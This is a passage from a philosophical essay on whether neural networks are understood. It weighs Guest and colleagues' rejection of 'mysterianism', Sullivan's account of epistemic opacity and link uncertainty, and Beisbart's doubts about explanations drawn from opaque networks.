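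According to Gyges, a language model is an unreliable source on how it works. When asked how it added two numbers, it describes carrying digits, as people learn to do at school. Researchers who looked at its activations found a different method, which appears to involve turning the numbers into positions on a circle or helix. The model's explanation resembles what a person would write because it learned from text that people wrote.

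People can lose the design records of conventional machines too. When Jonas and Kording treated a processor as if its design were unknown, standard methods from neuroscience revealed little about how it worked. This suggests that a chip is understandable largely because people kept its design documents, and that an old program whose programmers have left may fall between a kernel and a network in how well people understand it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues instead that trained networks are good test cases for neuroscience because nobody knows the answer in advance. A researcher who already knows how a system works may credit a method with a discovery that came from that knowledge.

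The analogy's premise also depends on people continuing to write and read software. If an AI system wrote part of a kernel and nobody studied it, someone with a question about that part would find test results but no person who understood it. The code would at least be in a language designed for people to read, so somebody could still work it out.

### Is it enough to know the units and the task?

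Guest and colleagues go further than the analogy, arguing in their 2026 paper that experts already understand networks, so there is no lack of understanding to excuse. They say we know a network's structure because people designed it, and we know what it is for and which function its makers wanted it to approximate. They call the contrary view mysterianism, after the idea that the human mind can't be understood, and consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" when applied to machines that people built. They also argue that the word "understanding" has become a way to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. Yarkoni, in *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, had earlier called a similar view surprising and troubling.

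They also answer the objection that networks surprise their makers. All computational systems sometimes behave in ways people can't predict or control. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, obeys equations that fit on a few lines, but a tiny change in its starting position soon leads to a very different motion. Physicists still think they understand pendulums. If the same standard applies to networks, an unexpected output isn't evidence that we don't understand them.

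Guest and colleagues' case about units resembles the last argument from LessWrong. They say a unit does roughly what logistic regression does, which statisticians understand, and ask what changes when there are thousands of units. They accept that something remains unknown, but say it is in the data the model has stored in compressed form. On this view, someone can understand how a network works without knowing that data, much as they can understand how a database works without having read its contents.

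This position is right that "nobody knows how neural networks work" is false as a general statement, as the earlier sections on training and the limits of computation show. It is also right to reject the argument that networks may be conscious because we don't understand them. Not knowing how a mechanism works isn't evidence that it is doing any particular thing.

The position leaves out the algorithm, which is the middle of Marr's three levels. The number of units matters because a combination of units can do things that no single unit can. A large network can play expert chess, although one logistic regression can't compute XOR. Similarly, physicists who knew how two particles collide still had to develop statistical mechanics to explain how enormous numbers of them behave.

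The comparison with a database fails for a related reason. People write the procedure a database uses to answer queries, and others can look it up, whereas training produces a network's procedure along with whatever the network stores. Knowing what is stored isn't enough to know the procedure. For example, a programmer could build a database of chess positions and game results, then add a hidden step for positions that aren't in it. The software tries every line of play two moves deep and reports a win if all of them lead to a win for the same player. Someone who had read all the records and knew the query language would still be wrong about how the system handles a new position.

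Describing a network as compressed data therefore leaves open which algorithm it uses, because the same data can be compressed in many ways. A chess network might reduce each position to the total value of each side's pieces, which would make any two positions with the same pieces equal, wherever the pieces stood. A network that also tracked threats would compress the same games differently and make different mistakes. Gyges makes a similar point about the claim that language models are "just statistics", which is accurate but explains almost nothing about a particular model, just as saying that rivers are just water explains almost nothing about a particular river.

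Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. If it means knowing a system's equations and purpose, we understand every trained network. But that definition leaves out knowledge that has practical uses. Suppose a phone app estimates the carbohydrates in a meal for people with diabetes. It might look up values that an expert checked, or it might guess from the name of the dish. The app's purpose and the processor's instruction set are the same in both cases, but a patient about to take insulin would want to know which method it used. A stricter definition, which also requires knowing how the system gets its answer, is more helpful here because we could find that out and would act on it.

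### Can an opaque network help explain the world?

Sullivan asks a different question, whether scientists can use a network that they don't understand to understand something else. This is closer to the way most people use a computer. Sullivan uses "epistemic opacity", a term introduced by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for the extent to which a model's process is inaccessible to the scientists who work with it. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity.

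The argument begins with a fully transparent model, which the economist Thomas Schelling used in 1971 to study segregation. Two kinds of coin are placed on a checkerboard. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square, and the process repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

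Anyone can follow these rules, but they show only that mild preferences could produce segregation. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that such preferences influenced where people moved. They had none when the model appeared, and later studies supplied only a little. Knowing the programming language used to run the model, or where a particular coin went, would not have helped them explain a real city's segregation.

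Sullivan then applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. Researchers used it to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, and it was 15% more accurate than the alternatives. One of the researchers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network shows that it is possible to predict such illnesses from records alone, but not why a given entry in the records goes with a given illness. Sullivan attributes this gap mainly to missing medical evidence, but accepts that opacity can stop people from understanding the network itself.

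Evidence about the link is harder to separate from knowledge of the network than this suggests. Sullivan describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but relied on the snow in the background. Researchers can discover such a shortcut with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the answer. The map gives them rough knowledge of how the network works, and without it they might have trusted the wrong link. Sullivan replies that this high-level knowledge can be enough, even if the details stay hidden. That is reasonable for snow, which people can recognise on a map, but less so for a pattern across hundreds of entries in a medical record.

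In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. A network can explain why something happened only if it contains an explanation, such as a law or a mechanism, and scientists typically can't tell whether it does. Suppose that a network correctly predicts tomorrow's temperature. Its users can say only that the inputs had certain values today, that the network's function turns those values into this prediction, and that the function has been reliable. These facts give them good reason to expect that temperature but don't explain why it will occur.

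A conventional weather simulation may be just as obscure to its user. But its programmers built in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and also explain many other things. The user can depend on the programmers' understanding in the way Hardwig describes. The developers of the weather networks that Beisbart discusses used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, so the user has no one with that kind of understanding to depend on.

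Researchers have found an explanation inside a network in at least one case. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and moons and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network's design, along with the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies.

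Beisbart still accepts that scientists can use an opaque network as one tool in a longer investigation, and he thinks this is mostly what Sullivan and other optimists mean. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner defend the optimists' side in neuroscience. Critics there complain that researchers who model the brain with networks are replacing one black box with another. Crook and Kästner accept that the networks are difficult to understand, but deny that researchers have to give up understanding the brain to get better predictions.
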